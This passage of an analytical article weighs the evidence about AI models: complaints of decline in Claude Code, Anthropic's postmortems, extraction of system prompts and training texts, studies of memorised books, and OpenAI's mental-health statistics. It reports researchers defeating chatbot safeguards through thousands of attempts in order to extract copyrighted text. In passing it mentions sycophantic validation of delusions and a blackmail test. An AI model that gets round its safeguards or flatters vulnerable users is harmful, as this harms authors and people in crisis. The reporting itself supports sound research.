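BridgeMind would then have got the same headline from an unchanged model. It could have rerun the original six tasks many times each to learn whether Opus 4.6 had changed. Six tasks would still be too few to say much about the model in general.

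The mistake was easy to suspect from the start. In a Hacker News thread, *Claude Opus 4.6 accuracy on BridgeBench hallucination test drops* (2026), one reader noticed that the site gave no sample size and guessed that BridgeMind had run the test once. Another objected that randomness was no excuse, since he judged a model by its worst performance on his own work. That is a sensible way to choose a tool, but one bad run doesn't show a decline, because bad runs also happened before April. A third thought that 15 points was too big a gap to be chance. He may have been right, but a change in the questions could also explain a gap that wasn't due to chance.

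Anthropic later admitted to real problems, but that didn't make the post sound evidence. According to the company's dates, BridgeMind ran its test during a six-day gap when none of the three faults was active in an up-to-date copy of Claude Code.

### The postmortem of 23 April

The argument was still going in the middle of the month. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that Anthropic had lowered the effort level quietly, and that a spokesperson had pointed to an entry in the changelog. Two days later Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) described people swapping anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed. On 23 April Anthropic published its postmortem, an engineering report on what had gone wrong, and traced the complaints to three changes in the product:

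| Change | Active | Why internal tests didn't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | They showed slightly worse results and much less waiting, which Anthropic judged a good trade |
| Bug that deleted earlier thinking | 26 March to 10 April | It arose only in sessions left idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | The tests run before release found no problem, and a broader set found one later |

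The bug came from an attempt to save time. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old thinking once. Instead, it kept clearing the thinking on every turn for the rest of the session, sometimes in the middle of a task. Claude continued working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic believes the same bug made some users reach their usage limits early. The company took more than a week to find the cause.

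The third change added limits to the system prompt of 25 words between Claude's tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran more tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7. If enough tests are run, one will show a drop by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when the drop appears in both models.

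A drop that small would be hard to notice in use. If the figure means 3 percentage points, someone who gave Claude Code 20 tasks a day would have had two or three extra failures in the four days before Anthropic removed the instruction. Marginlab's tracker would have run only 200 tasks in that time, far too few to detect the drop.

Anthropic also stated that the API was unaffected. If so, a researcher who had sent Claude the same questions through the API every day that spring would have found no decline, and could have wrongly concluded from good data that the people complaining had imagined one.

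The postmortem confirmed that Claude Code had got worse for some people. Willison (2026) wrote the next day that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems", but that the models were not to blame. The users were partly right about the cause, because lower effort means less thinking and the bug discarded thinking. But Anthropic didn't list hiding the thinking as a cause, and it denied weakening the model.

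Anthropic was generous to itself in saying "We never intentionally degrade our models". That may be true of the weights, but the company had knowingly accepted slightly worse answers from Claude Code in exchange for speed and lower token use. Some users thought speed was a pretext for saving money, and one, quoted by InfoQ, called latency "a convenient excuse". Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that computing power was a constraint across the industry, which gave it a motive to use less, but doesn't show that this was the deciding reason.

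### The fall that the postmortem leaves out

None of the three changes can explain the February decline in Vanik's logs. Reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 3.2 in the week of 23 February. That drop was about two-thirds of the total fall to the end of March, and it happened before Anthropic changed the default effort. By then, his estimate of the length of Claude's thinking had also fallen by two-thirds.

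The new model is one possible explanation. Christie (2026), in *Claude Code EAP Report*, compared Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 over 2,837 of his own Claude Code tasks. The newer model made 44 per cent more tool calls per task and produced about two and a half times as much output. Switching models can therefore change how Claude Code works without any fault in the software, though Christie's totals don't show that it lowers the number of files read per edit. A lower number wouldn't necessarily mean worse work either, if the new model needed fewer files to get an edit right.

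Adaptive thinking is another possible cause, and Cherny's findings from the five sessions make it the better supported of the two. But the user had chosen those sessions because they went wrong, and Cherny was still investigating when he wrote. The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic had ruled it out or considered it a separate matter.

There is also weak evidence of trouble outside Claude Code. In *Is Opus 4.6 broken?*, a thread started by Peter_Jaeger on the forum of Cursor, a rival programming tool, a user described buggy code and unfinished plans of a kind he hadn't seen until about the week before. Cursor has its own harness, so none of Anthropic's three changes should have affected him. This is only one person's complaint, and Cursor's software may have had faults of its own, but many similar reports would have suggested that the model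 was at fault.

Finally, Vanik's own work may have changed in February in ways his report doesn't describe. Somebody could separate these explanations by giving Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 the same programming tasks in the same version of Claude Code, and counting the files each model read and the tasks it solved. They would run Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking on and then off.

### The postmortem of September 2025

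Anthropic had faced a similar dispute seven months earlier. In August and early September 2025 users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and many suspected the company was trying to save money. On 9 September Willison (2025) reproduced a notice in which Anthropic admitted to two bugs. Eight days later, a fuller postmortem described three bugs.

One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ (2025) reports that in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A second bug corrupted the text as the model produced it, and a third made the software mishandle the choice of the next token. This time the faults were in the infrastructure that runs the model, so programmers using the API were affected too.

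The faults hit only some requests, so someone who sent Sonnet 4 ten requests at the worst hour had a 17 per cent chance of missing the routing bug, if each request was routed independently. The answer to a misrouted request might also have looked normal. Anthropic wrote that the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, which left it with a confusing mix of reports.

Willison quotes the company's response to the suspicion that it lowered quality to save money: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Outsiders could not check this, but the bugs explain the complaints without any deliberate reduction.

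In both disputes users noticed a real decline that Anthropic's own tests had missed, but nothing that came out supported the popular explanation that the company had deliberately weakened the model. Anthropic's early accounts were also incomplete. Its first notice in 2025 did not mention one of the bugs, and Cherny wrote the first reply in 2026 while another bug was still active. An early explanation therefore deserves some weight where the company admits a problem, but much less where it seems to rule one out.

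A daily test through the API might have caught the 2025 bugs but could not have caught the 2026 ones. Comparing the model's weights would not have helped in either case, because they hadn't changed.

### What a careful reader should have believed, date by date

The Claude Code dispute can be worked through with Bayes' rule. Since more than two explanations were in play, it is easier to follow each one's probability than to use a single pair of odds. At the start of March a reader might have considered three:

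- No decline: nothing Anthropic did made Claude Code noticeably worse for a sizeable group of users.
- Product change: a setting, a bug or an instruction made it worse.
- Weaker model: Anthropic was secretly serving a weaker model under the same name.

For each new piece of evidence, the reader multiplies the probability of each explanation by a weight, which represents how likely that evidence would be if the explanation were true. She then divides each result by their total so that the three probabilities add up to 100 per cent again. Only the ratios between the weights matter. The starting probabilities and all the weights below are illustrative guesses.

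| Date | New evidence | Weights (none : product : weaker) | No decline | Product change | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of March | None yet | | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| End of March | Complaints spread | 1 : 2 : 2 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| Early April | Laurenzo's complaint | 1 : 3 : 3 | 33% | 53% | 13% |
| 6 April | Cherny's replies | 1 : 3 : 1 | 16% | 77% | 6% |
| 12 April | BridgeBench | 1 : 1 : 1 | 16% | 77% | 6% |
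| 23 April | Postmortem | 1 : 20 : 4 | 1% | 97% | 2% |

For example, the row for Laurenzo's complaint starts from 60, 32 and 8. Multiplying these by 1, 3 and 3 gives 60, 96 and 24, which add up to 180. Dividing each by 180 gives 33, 53 and 13 per cent.

The March complaints are weak evidence because people complain about nearly every popular model, whether or not it has changed. They still count for something, especially since similar complaints turned out to be right in September 2025. They are equally good evidence for a product change and for a weaker model, because users can't tell the two apart.

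Laurenzo's complaint gets a weight of only three, despite its 234,760 tool calls, because they all came from one person whose work was changing. Among thousands of heavy users, some will have logs that appear to show a decline when there has been none, and those users are the most likely to publish their logs. Even so, by early April it was more likely than not that Claude Code had got worse, and dismissing the complaints as nostalgia would have been overconfident.

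Cherny's replies were evidence of a product change, because he confirmed that Anthropic had lowered the default effort and found a possible fault in adaptive thinking. A fall in quality is more plausible when a company has just lowered a setting that affects it, so his first reply should have counted against Anthropic rather than settling the matter in its favour.

The BridgeBench headline should not have changed a reader's estimate of whether Anthropic was serving a weaker model, because it resulted from BridgeMind adding 24 questions. A reader who took the headline at face value might have thought it five times as likely to appear if the model were weaker than if it were not, and so raised the probability of a weaker model from 6 to 26 per cent.

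The postmortem gets by far the largest weights. Companies seldom publish a dated list of their own mistakes when nothing has gone wrong. A company hiding a weaker model might publish one as a cover story, so that explanation still gets a weight of four. But this would be risky, because many employees and customers could contradict it.

The starting point doesn't affect the result much. A suspicious reader who began with a 25 per cent chance of a weaker model and a 55 per cent chance of no decline would have ended at about 8 per cent for a weaker model and 92 per cent for a product change. The result depends more on treating each row as separate evidence. Laurenzo's was one of the complaints, and it prompted many more, so counting those later posts again in April would have exaggerated the case.

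The 97 per cent also applies only to the claim that some change to the product made Claude Code worse, not to the claim that Anthropic's three changes explain everything users noticed. Vanik's February figures are evidence against the second claim, and the postmortem gives no other explanation for them.

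## Judging text extracted from a model

Some people ask a model to print its hidden instructions or a document from its training, rather than wait for the company to explain the model. The model may reproduce the text word for word, reconstruct it loosely or invent it, and the output is equally fluent in all three cases.

A loose reconstruction can easily be mistaken for the original. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to recover *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1. The model wrote a scene with the right characters and plot, but it wrote "A shadow emerged from the trees" where the novel has the shadow emerge "from the dark of the wood". None of the model's text matched the book closely enough, for long enough, to count as a copy.

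### Leaked system prompts

A system prompt is part of the conversation the model is processing, so the model only has to copy it. The model can reproduce a training document only from the traces that training left in its weights, and most documents leave too little for that. An extracted system prompt is therefore more likely to be accurate than an extracted training document, but it still needs checking.

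Extracted text can occasionally be checked against an original. In *Just Ask* (2026), a system prompt extracted from Grok scored 0.89 for similarity to the one xAI had published. The score compares meaning, so it doesn't show that the wording was exact.

Many companies publish no original, so people compare leaked copies with one another. *AISPA* (2026), an audit of system prompts, used this measure:

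overlap = 2 × matching characters ÷ (length of copy A + length of copy B)

A low overlap doesn't prove that either copy is fake. Two copies of GPT-5's prompt overlapped by 26.1 per cent, apparently because people had extracted them on different dates and with different tools switched on. One copy of Claude Opus 4.6's prompt has 102,000 characters and another has 237,000, because the longer one includes full descriptions of the tools. Even if the longer copy contained every character of the shorter one, their overlap would be 60 per cent.

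A high overlap can also mislead if one collector copied from another. For 38 prompts, *AISPA* found no second copy, so judging their authenticity depends on the collectors' accounts of how they obtained them.

### The soul document

The best-known extraction of a training document began on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Richard Weiss, who regularly looks for such texts, asked the model for its system prompt. He knew that Claude models since Claude 4 tended to invent sections of it, but some answers included a section called "soul_overview", which seemed too specific to be invented.

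He then recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens describing the character and values that Anthropic wanted Claude to have. Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, quotes his account of regenerating the response ten times and finding only one deviation, a missing parenthesis. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'* overstated this by saying the text was exactly the same every time, but it also reported that Reddit users had obtained identical snippets.

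In comments on the forum LessWrong, Weiss linked to a comparison of his copy with one from a user on X. Some sections matched word for word, although the two conversations had started differently. He had also used the API, which leaves out the app's system prompt, so the text probably came from the model's weights.

Weiss accepted that he couldn't rule out a "consistent hallucination", and he was right to be careful, because everyone who obtained the text was questioning the same weights. If training had given Opus 4.5 a strong tendency to describe itself in certain words, they would all have received those words whether or not the document existed. Models can be consistently wrong. For example, 33 models failed Opper's car-wash question ten times out of ten.

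Ten runs of one model may therefore deserve little more weight than one, because they are not independent. Their weight depends on how the software picks tokens. At temperature 0, an invented text repeats almost as exactly as a real one. With ordinary random sampling, agreement over thousands of words is much better evidence, because invented text soon starts to differ between runs. But even that agreement shows only that the model has memorised something, which could be a fake Anthropic document that somebody posted online before the model was trained.

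Better tests change something that should affect the result if the text is real, such as which model is used. Weiss reportedly couldn't get the document from the earlier Claude Opus 4. That counts against the idea that any Claude model would make up such a text, but Opus 4.5 might still have invented it.

Another test is to check whether the output is just as stable where the model should have no text to remember. When Weiss had Opus 4.5 continue past the apparent end of the document, 20 short continuations showed no agreement at all, so the model did not produce stable text for every request of this kind. A further control would be to ask for a document with a made-up title, such as "travel_overview". If the model produced the same travel document ten times, the ten matching soul documents would be very weak evidence that it had memorised a text.

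The strongest check on extracted text is a copy of the original from a source other than the model, or at least confirmation from someone who has seen the original. By 2 December Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, had confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it. She added that the extractions "aren't always completely accurate, but most are pretty faithful to the underlying document".

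That confirmed that the document existed, but not that any particular sentence in the extracted copy was accurate. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* reported her as saying that Weiss's version was "pretty faithful", but her statement was about most of the extractions and did not single out his.

### Comparing it with the published constitution

On 21 January 2026 Anthropic published a longer version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It runs to more than 35,000 tokens, according to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). In the discussion under Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Claude's new constitution*, a company employee said that Opus 4.5 had been trained on an earlier version. Another comment said the new text kept almost all of the soul document "up to a bit of copyediting" and added a lot.

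| Extracted in late 2025 | Published in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's mission is "to develop AI that is safe, beneficial, and understandable" | Its mission is "to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI" |
| "This isn't cognitive dissonance but rather a calculated bet" | "We don't think this is a contradiction; rather, it's a calculated bet" |
| Models may have "explicitly or subtly wrong values" | Models may have "overtly or subtly harmful values" |
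| Claude is "core to the source of almost all of Anthropic's revenue" | Claude is "central to Anthropic's commercial success" |

The matches are strong evidence that Weiss had recovered real text. For example, both versions have the same 30 or so words in a row just after the "calculated bet". Weiss's copy was online weeks before the constitution, so neither he nor the model could have taken the words from the published version.

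The differences are much harder to interpret, because either Anthropic changed the wording or the model got it wrong. The model may have reproduced the mission statement incorrectly, since Weiss had noticed that the end of that sentence varied from run to run while the rest of the paragraph was stable. But Anthropic may also have rewritten it. Some readers suspected that the model had made up the line about revenue. The published text makes a similar point about commercial success, so the idea was probably in the original even if the wording wasn't.

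One commenter under the announcement argued that the extraction also contained a false rule, which let operators switch on explicit sexual content even though Anthropic's terms forbid it. The commenter suggested that later stages of training had altered what the model recalled. If so, every run could produce the same false rule, because all the runs use the same altered weights. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the original had no such rule, and the commenter hadn't seen the original.

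If a paragraph appears in the constitution but not in the extracted text, Anthropic may have added it later, or Opus 4.5 may have failed to reproduce it. To separate errors from revisions, somebody would have to compare the extracted text with the version Anthropic used for Opus 4.5. Another commenter asked to read that version for this purpose.

Even a perfect copy would show only what Anthropic trained the model on, not how the model behaves. Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to the constitution.

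### Texts the model cannot have seen

A model can invent the same text repeatedly. To account for this, researchers who study memorised text run the same test on control texts that the model cannot have seen, usually because they were written after its training.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that searched for a short prompt that would make a model produce a given sentence, and treated success as a sign of memorisation. With Llama 2 13B, the method worked on the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's much-quoted line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." But it also worked on something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in the 2026 NBA Finals, which the model could not have memorised because it was trained years earlier. The model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but this method can't show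 that it did.

Controls also allow a researcher to calculate how surprising a result is. She scores the suspect text and the controls by how readily the model produces them, then works out:

*p*-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (number of controls + 1)

If the suspect text beats all 99 controls, the *p*-value is 1 per cent, meaning an unseen text of the same kind would do that well at most one time in 100. The controls have to resemble the suspect text in source, format and length, or the comparison is unfair.

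Controls, which test the model on passages it wasn't trained on, matter most when the passages are short. On Wikipedia articles, the open model OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next ten tokens of unseen passages about 24 per cent as often as it did for passages from its training data. So roughly a quarter of its apparent successes at recalling training passages came from predictable writing rather than memory.

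### The probability of extraction

Work on extracting text from commercial chatbots goes back to 2023, when Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output passages of its training data. OpenAI had not published that data, so the researchers compared the output with a large collection of text that was probably in it. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

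A copied passage establishes an existence claim, but not how readily the model produces it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the chance that it would produce exactly the next 50. This is the probability of extraction:

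probability of extraction = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Each *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token after all the text before it. Even if every *p* is 90 per cent, the product is only about 0.5 per cent for 50 tokens and 0.003 per cent for 100. A study that requires longer exact matches will therefore find fewer of them in the same model.

The researchers set a cautious threshold, counting a passage as extracted only if the model had at least a 0.1 per cent chance of producing it, or about one success in 1,000 tries. They also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on a novel published after the model was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had as much as a one-in-a-quadrillion chance.

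They then moved this test through each book in small steps and worked out how much of the book lay in passages above a chosen probability:

| Book and model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 75% | 43% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 1 65B | 25% | 15% | 4% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

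Someone could therefore report that 91 per cent of the Harry Potter book can be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, or 43 per cent, and both would be accurate. The choice of book matters even more. The model had memorised hardly any of *Sandman Slim*, whose author, Richard Kadrey, sued Meta over its use of books.

An average over many books hides these extremes. Across random passages from the collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that the researchers drew on, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent. A company could quote that figure to argue that memorisation is rare, and an author could reply that the same model had memorised almost all of *1984*. Such arguments matter in copyright lawsuits, including The New York Times's case against OpenAI.

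### Books from commercial models

Outsiders can't calculate these probabilities for most commercial models, because the companies don't reveal the probability of every token. Ahmed and colleagues instead asked four models to continue a book from its opening words and measured how much of it came back. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched almost exactly and came in the right order. These are their results for the same Harry Potter book, from August and September 2025:

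| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

As a control, the researchers tried to extract a novel from July 2025, too new for any of the four models to have seen, and failed with all of them. That failure and the length of the matches make it very unlikely that the models invented the Harry Potter text.

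The table is not a ranking of companies, because each figure comes from a single run, with settings that the researchers chose separately for each model to get as much text as possible. This book was also unusual, since most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less.

A model may have memorised more of a book than a low extraction figure suggests. GPT-4.1's figure was 4 per cent, about 3,200 words, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. The refusal shows that a safeguard worked at that point, but the rest of the book may still be in the weights.

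### Five words or fifty tokens

In 2026 another paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books after further training. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that the method behind this figure is invalid. He went public partly because people planning lawsuits had asked him about citing it.

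The researchers counted any match of five or more words, while the usual minimum in the field is 50 tokens. For each excerpt of a few hundred words, they gave the model a detailed summary and collected 100 attempts at reproducing it. A book of 300 excerpts would yield 30,000 attempts, about 100 times as much text as the book. They compared each attempt with the entire book, and if a phrase matched once, they counted it everywhere it appeared.

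With that much output, coincidences become likely. Suppose an ordinary phrase such as "two cups on the table" has a one-in-10,000 chance (an invented figure) of appearing in any one attempt. The chance that it appears at least once in 30,000 attempts is 95 per cent.

The summaries were a second problem, because they often contained exact phrases from the book. The researchers removed any overlap of five or more words with the prompt. But a summary could still supply names, the order of events and shorter phrases, which make it easier for a model to match the original wording without having memorised it.

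Cooper has a stake in this, since he is a lead author of the rival studies, but anyone can check his objections against the paper's method. His objections don't show that the models had memorised little. He accepts that the paper also found genuine copies, some hundreds of words long, and says he can't tell whether its claims are seriously overstated or mostly wrong. The researchers could find out by running the same procedure on a book published after the models' training. If it "recovered" 60 per cent of that book, most of the 85 to 90 per cent would not be evidence of memorisation.

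### What ordinary users receive

None of these figures measures how often ordinary users receive copied text. A 50 per cent probability of extraction means that someone who types in the preceding 50 tokens of the book has an even chance of getting the continuation. If one conversation in a million contained such a passage (an invented figure), about one in two million would produce the continuation. The open models in the 2025 study had also been trained only to continue text, not to answer questions or refuse requests as a chatbot does.

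The effort needed to extract text varies a great deal between models. For the Harry Potter book, Ahmed and colleagues first had to defeat the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, which took 258 and 5,179 attempts respectively, so nobody would do this by accident. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the request to continue the book without that step, so anyone deliberately seeking the text could have tried the same thing.

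Some extractions come from a modified version of a model. In 2024 Rando and Tramèr recovered pieces of New York Times articles from ChatGPT after training it further through OpenAI's API. Cooper points out that the result was no longer the model most people used. The extraction was still good evidence that the original model had memorised the articles, because the further training had not included them.

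A model can also memorise text that no user will ever see. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found that a passage with a probability of one in 10²¹ could count as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B, because comparable text it had not been trained on was even less likely. At a billion tries a second, the passage would take about 32,000 years on average to appear. They therefore propose calling a text "extractable" only if the model has memorised it and is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of tries.

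## Reading the figures a company publishes

Outsiders can run their own tests on a model, but only the company has its ordinary users' conversations, so only it can estimate how often a behaviour occurs in them. People can't read billions of messages, so the company uses software to turn them into a statistic. Each step of that process involves a choice that can change the result.

| Step | What the company does | What to ask |
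|---|---|---|
| Sample | Selects conversations to examine | Is the sample random? Which products, languages and users does it leave out? |
| Classifier | Has an AI model label each one | How often is the model wrong, in each direction, on real conversations? |
| Threshold | Decides how strong a sign has to be to count | Would a slightly lower bar double the figure? |
| Denominator | Divides by messages, conversations or users | Over what period, and does it include uses where the behaviour couldn't occur? |
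| Publication | Picks which results to release | Which figures from the same analysis are missing? |

A sample can be unrepresentative even when it comes from real use. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic studied a pilot with outside users who had opted in. People who opt in may use Claude for less private matters than people who don't.

The same events give different percentages depending on the denominator. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in a week, and each has ten conversations of five messages. One person has a single conversation in which the classifier flags three messages. That is 0.1 per cent of users, 0.01 per cent of conversations and 0.006 per cent of messages. Google's 2024 figure for AI Overviews used another denominator, unique queries. The percentage of users also depends on the period covered. If a different 0.1 per cent of users had such a conversation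 every week, about 5 per cent would have had one by the end of a year, but if it was always the same people, the yearly figure would still be 0.1 per cent.

### OpenAI's mental-health figures

The best-known figures of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which estimated the share of users who showed possible signs of three kinds of trouble. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted those shares into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's audience of more than 800 million a week.

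| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

In the suicide row, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

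If the estimate is right, 0.07 per cent and 560,000 are both true, but the percentage makes the problem sound negligible and the count makes it sound like an epidemic. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) used a percentage in its headline. *ChatGPT* (O'Dowd, 2025), a news item in the medical journal BMJ, used a count, "More than a million users".

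The percentage, about one in 1,400 users for psychosis or mania, better shows how unusual these users are. The total number is more useful for planning a crisis service, but it is a poor way to compare products. A chatbot with 8 million users and ten times ChatGPT's rate would have only 56,000 such users, a tenth of ChatGPT's total, so comparing totals would make it look safer despite its higher rate.

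Some of the coverage combined two separate categories. Futurism wrote that 2.4 million people were confiding in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. That figure is the sum of suicidal intent and emotional attachment, which EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* lists separately at 0.15 per cent each. Adding them also counts some people twice, because the categories overlap, as OpenAI warned in a footnote.

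OpenAI counted signs of distress whatever had caused them, so its figures can't show which crises followed from a sycophantic chatbot validating someone's delusions, though Futurism also called them perhaps the clearest insight yet into such crises. Platformer pointed out that 12.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so many troubled people would turn up among 800 million users of any product. Researchers would have to follow similar people who do and don't use ChatGPT to find out whether it makes people worse.

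OpenAI called the shares its "current best estimates" and said they might change materially. It warned that small differences in how it measured such rare conversations could have a large effect on the result, and that later figures might not be comparable. In Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*, the law professor Robin Feldman credited the company with "sharing statistics" but warned of the "powerful illusion" that chatbots create. Platformer's writer, who disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, hoped for updated data within six months or a year.

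### Counting something rare

OpenAI's caveat about measurement is more serious than it sounds. Suppose 0.07 per cent of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Out of a million users:

- 700 show real signs, and the classifier flags 630 of them.
- 999,300 don't, and the classifier flags 999 of them anyway.

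Only 630 of the 1,629 flagged users, or 39 per cent, are real cases. This share is the classifier's precision. Its recall is the share of real cases that it catches, here 90 per cent. A company that published the share of users flagged, without correcting for these errors, would report 0.16 per cent, more than twice the true figure.

OpenAI explains this trade-off in another footnote, and compares it to testing for a rare disease. But it doesn't give its own system's precision or recall, or say whether it corrected the 0.07 per cent for errors. If that is the uncorrected share, and the classifier misses 10 per cent of real cases, the true number depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, the usual correction gives about 530,000 people; with a rate of 0.05 per cent, it gives only about 180,000. If the classifier instead raised no false alarms but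 missed half the cases, the true figure would be 1.1 million.

False alarms distort the share of users more than the share of messages, because they fall on many different people. Suppose, using invented figures, that each user sends 50 messages a week and the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000. Those mistakes would make up only a tenth of the 0.01 per cent of messages that OpenAI reported. But if one flagged message is enough to count someone, they would wrongly mark 0.05 per cent of users, most of the 0.07 per cent reported. Requiring two flagged messages would remove nearly all of those false alarms, but it would also miss people who show a sign only once.

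OpenAI could estimate precision fairly easily by having clinicians read a few hundred randomly chosen flagged conversations. Recall is much harder to estimate. In the example above, the classifier missed 70 people out of a million, so someone who checked 10,000 unflagged users would expect to find fewer than one of the people it missed.

### How well ChatGPT replied

All these shares describe users. For a claim about ChatGPT's own behaviour, a reader needs to know how often it answered such people badly. OpenAI said that an update on 3 October had cut the replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent, and it supported this with three kinds of measurement:

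| Fall in bad replies | Real conversations, against August's GPT-5 | Hard cases graded by clinicians, against GPT-4o | Hard cases graded by software, against the previous GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 94% |

(OpenAI gave the last column as pass rates, such as a rise from 27 to 92 per cent for the first row. The table shows the fall in failures that this implies.)

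The clinicians found the smallest improvement in every row, but they compared the new model with a different predecessor, so this doesn't make the other columns wrong. The clinicians also disagreed among themselves about 23 to 29 per cent of the time, so there is no perfect standard here. Outside the company, an MIT lab that had earlier worked with OpenAI also found the new model significantly better in simulated mental-health crises, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

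The post doesn't give the rate of bad replies to distressed users. A 65 per cent fall could take it from 20 per cent to 7, or from 1 per cent to 0.35.

The pass rates on hard cases can't fill that gap. They come from the kind of test that companies publish in system cards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI built these tests around cases where its existing models were falling short, so the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI gave a similar warning with the scores for its voice model, GPT-Live-1.

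People mix the two kinds of rate anyway. UnHerd (2025) put the 91 per cent score for suicide and self-harm in the same sentence as "more than a million suicide-tinged chats weekly". The implied 9 per cent failure rate comes from conversations OpenAI chose because they were difficult, so it doesn't measure failures in ordinary conversations and may be far too high for them. Multiplying it by a million therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT fails about 100,000 people a week.

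Hard cases are still the right choice for comparing two versions of a model. If both pass 99.9 per cent of easy prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts can't distinguish them. But the comparison tends to favour the newer model, because the test targets the older one's weaknesses and the newer one may have weaknesses elsewhere. OpenAI also used the same definitions of good and bad replies to train the model and to track its progress. That is a reason for caution, because a perfect score on Anthropic's blackmail test didn't carry over to other situations.

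Readers also cannot safely compare scores from different system cards. In the October card, the August model scored 0.507 on emotional reliance. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported 0.688 for the August model under the same heading. The model was supposed to be identical, so the test had presumably changed, as OpenAI had warned it might.

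In the GPT-5.1 card, too, results on hard cases and in real use moved in opposite directions. On the mental-health test, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883, down from 0.944 for its predecessor. OpenAI called this a "slight regression", though the failure rate doubled, from 5.6 to 11.7 per cent. But when the company tried the new model on a small share of real users, it saw a slight improvement.

OpenAI said it had low confidence in the second result, with good reason. Suppose each model handles a million messages, 100 of them show signs of psychosis or mania, and the older model answers ten of those badly while the new one answers six badly. That looks like a 40 per cent improvement, but chance could easily produce it. Neither result proves which model is safer for the public. The hard test gives better evidence about the worst conversations, which OpenAI says are typically very long and include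 earlier bad replies from past models.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains on hard tests. Safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had "improved by 50%". The post doesn't give the scores before or after, so this could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90. It describes the risky conversations as rare but gives no new shares of users or messages to compare with October's.

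### Political bias in ChatGPT's replies

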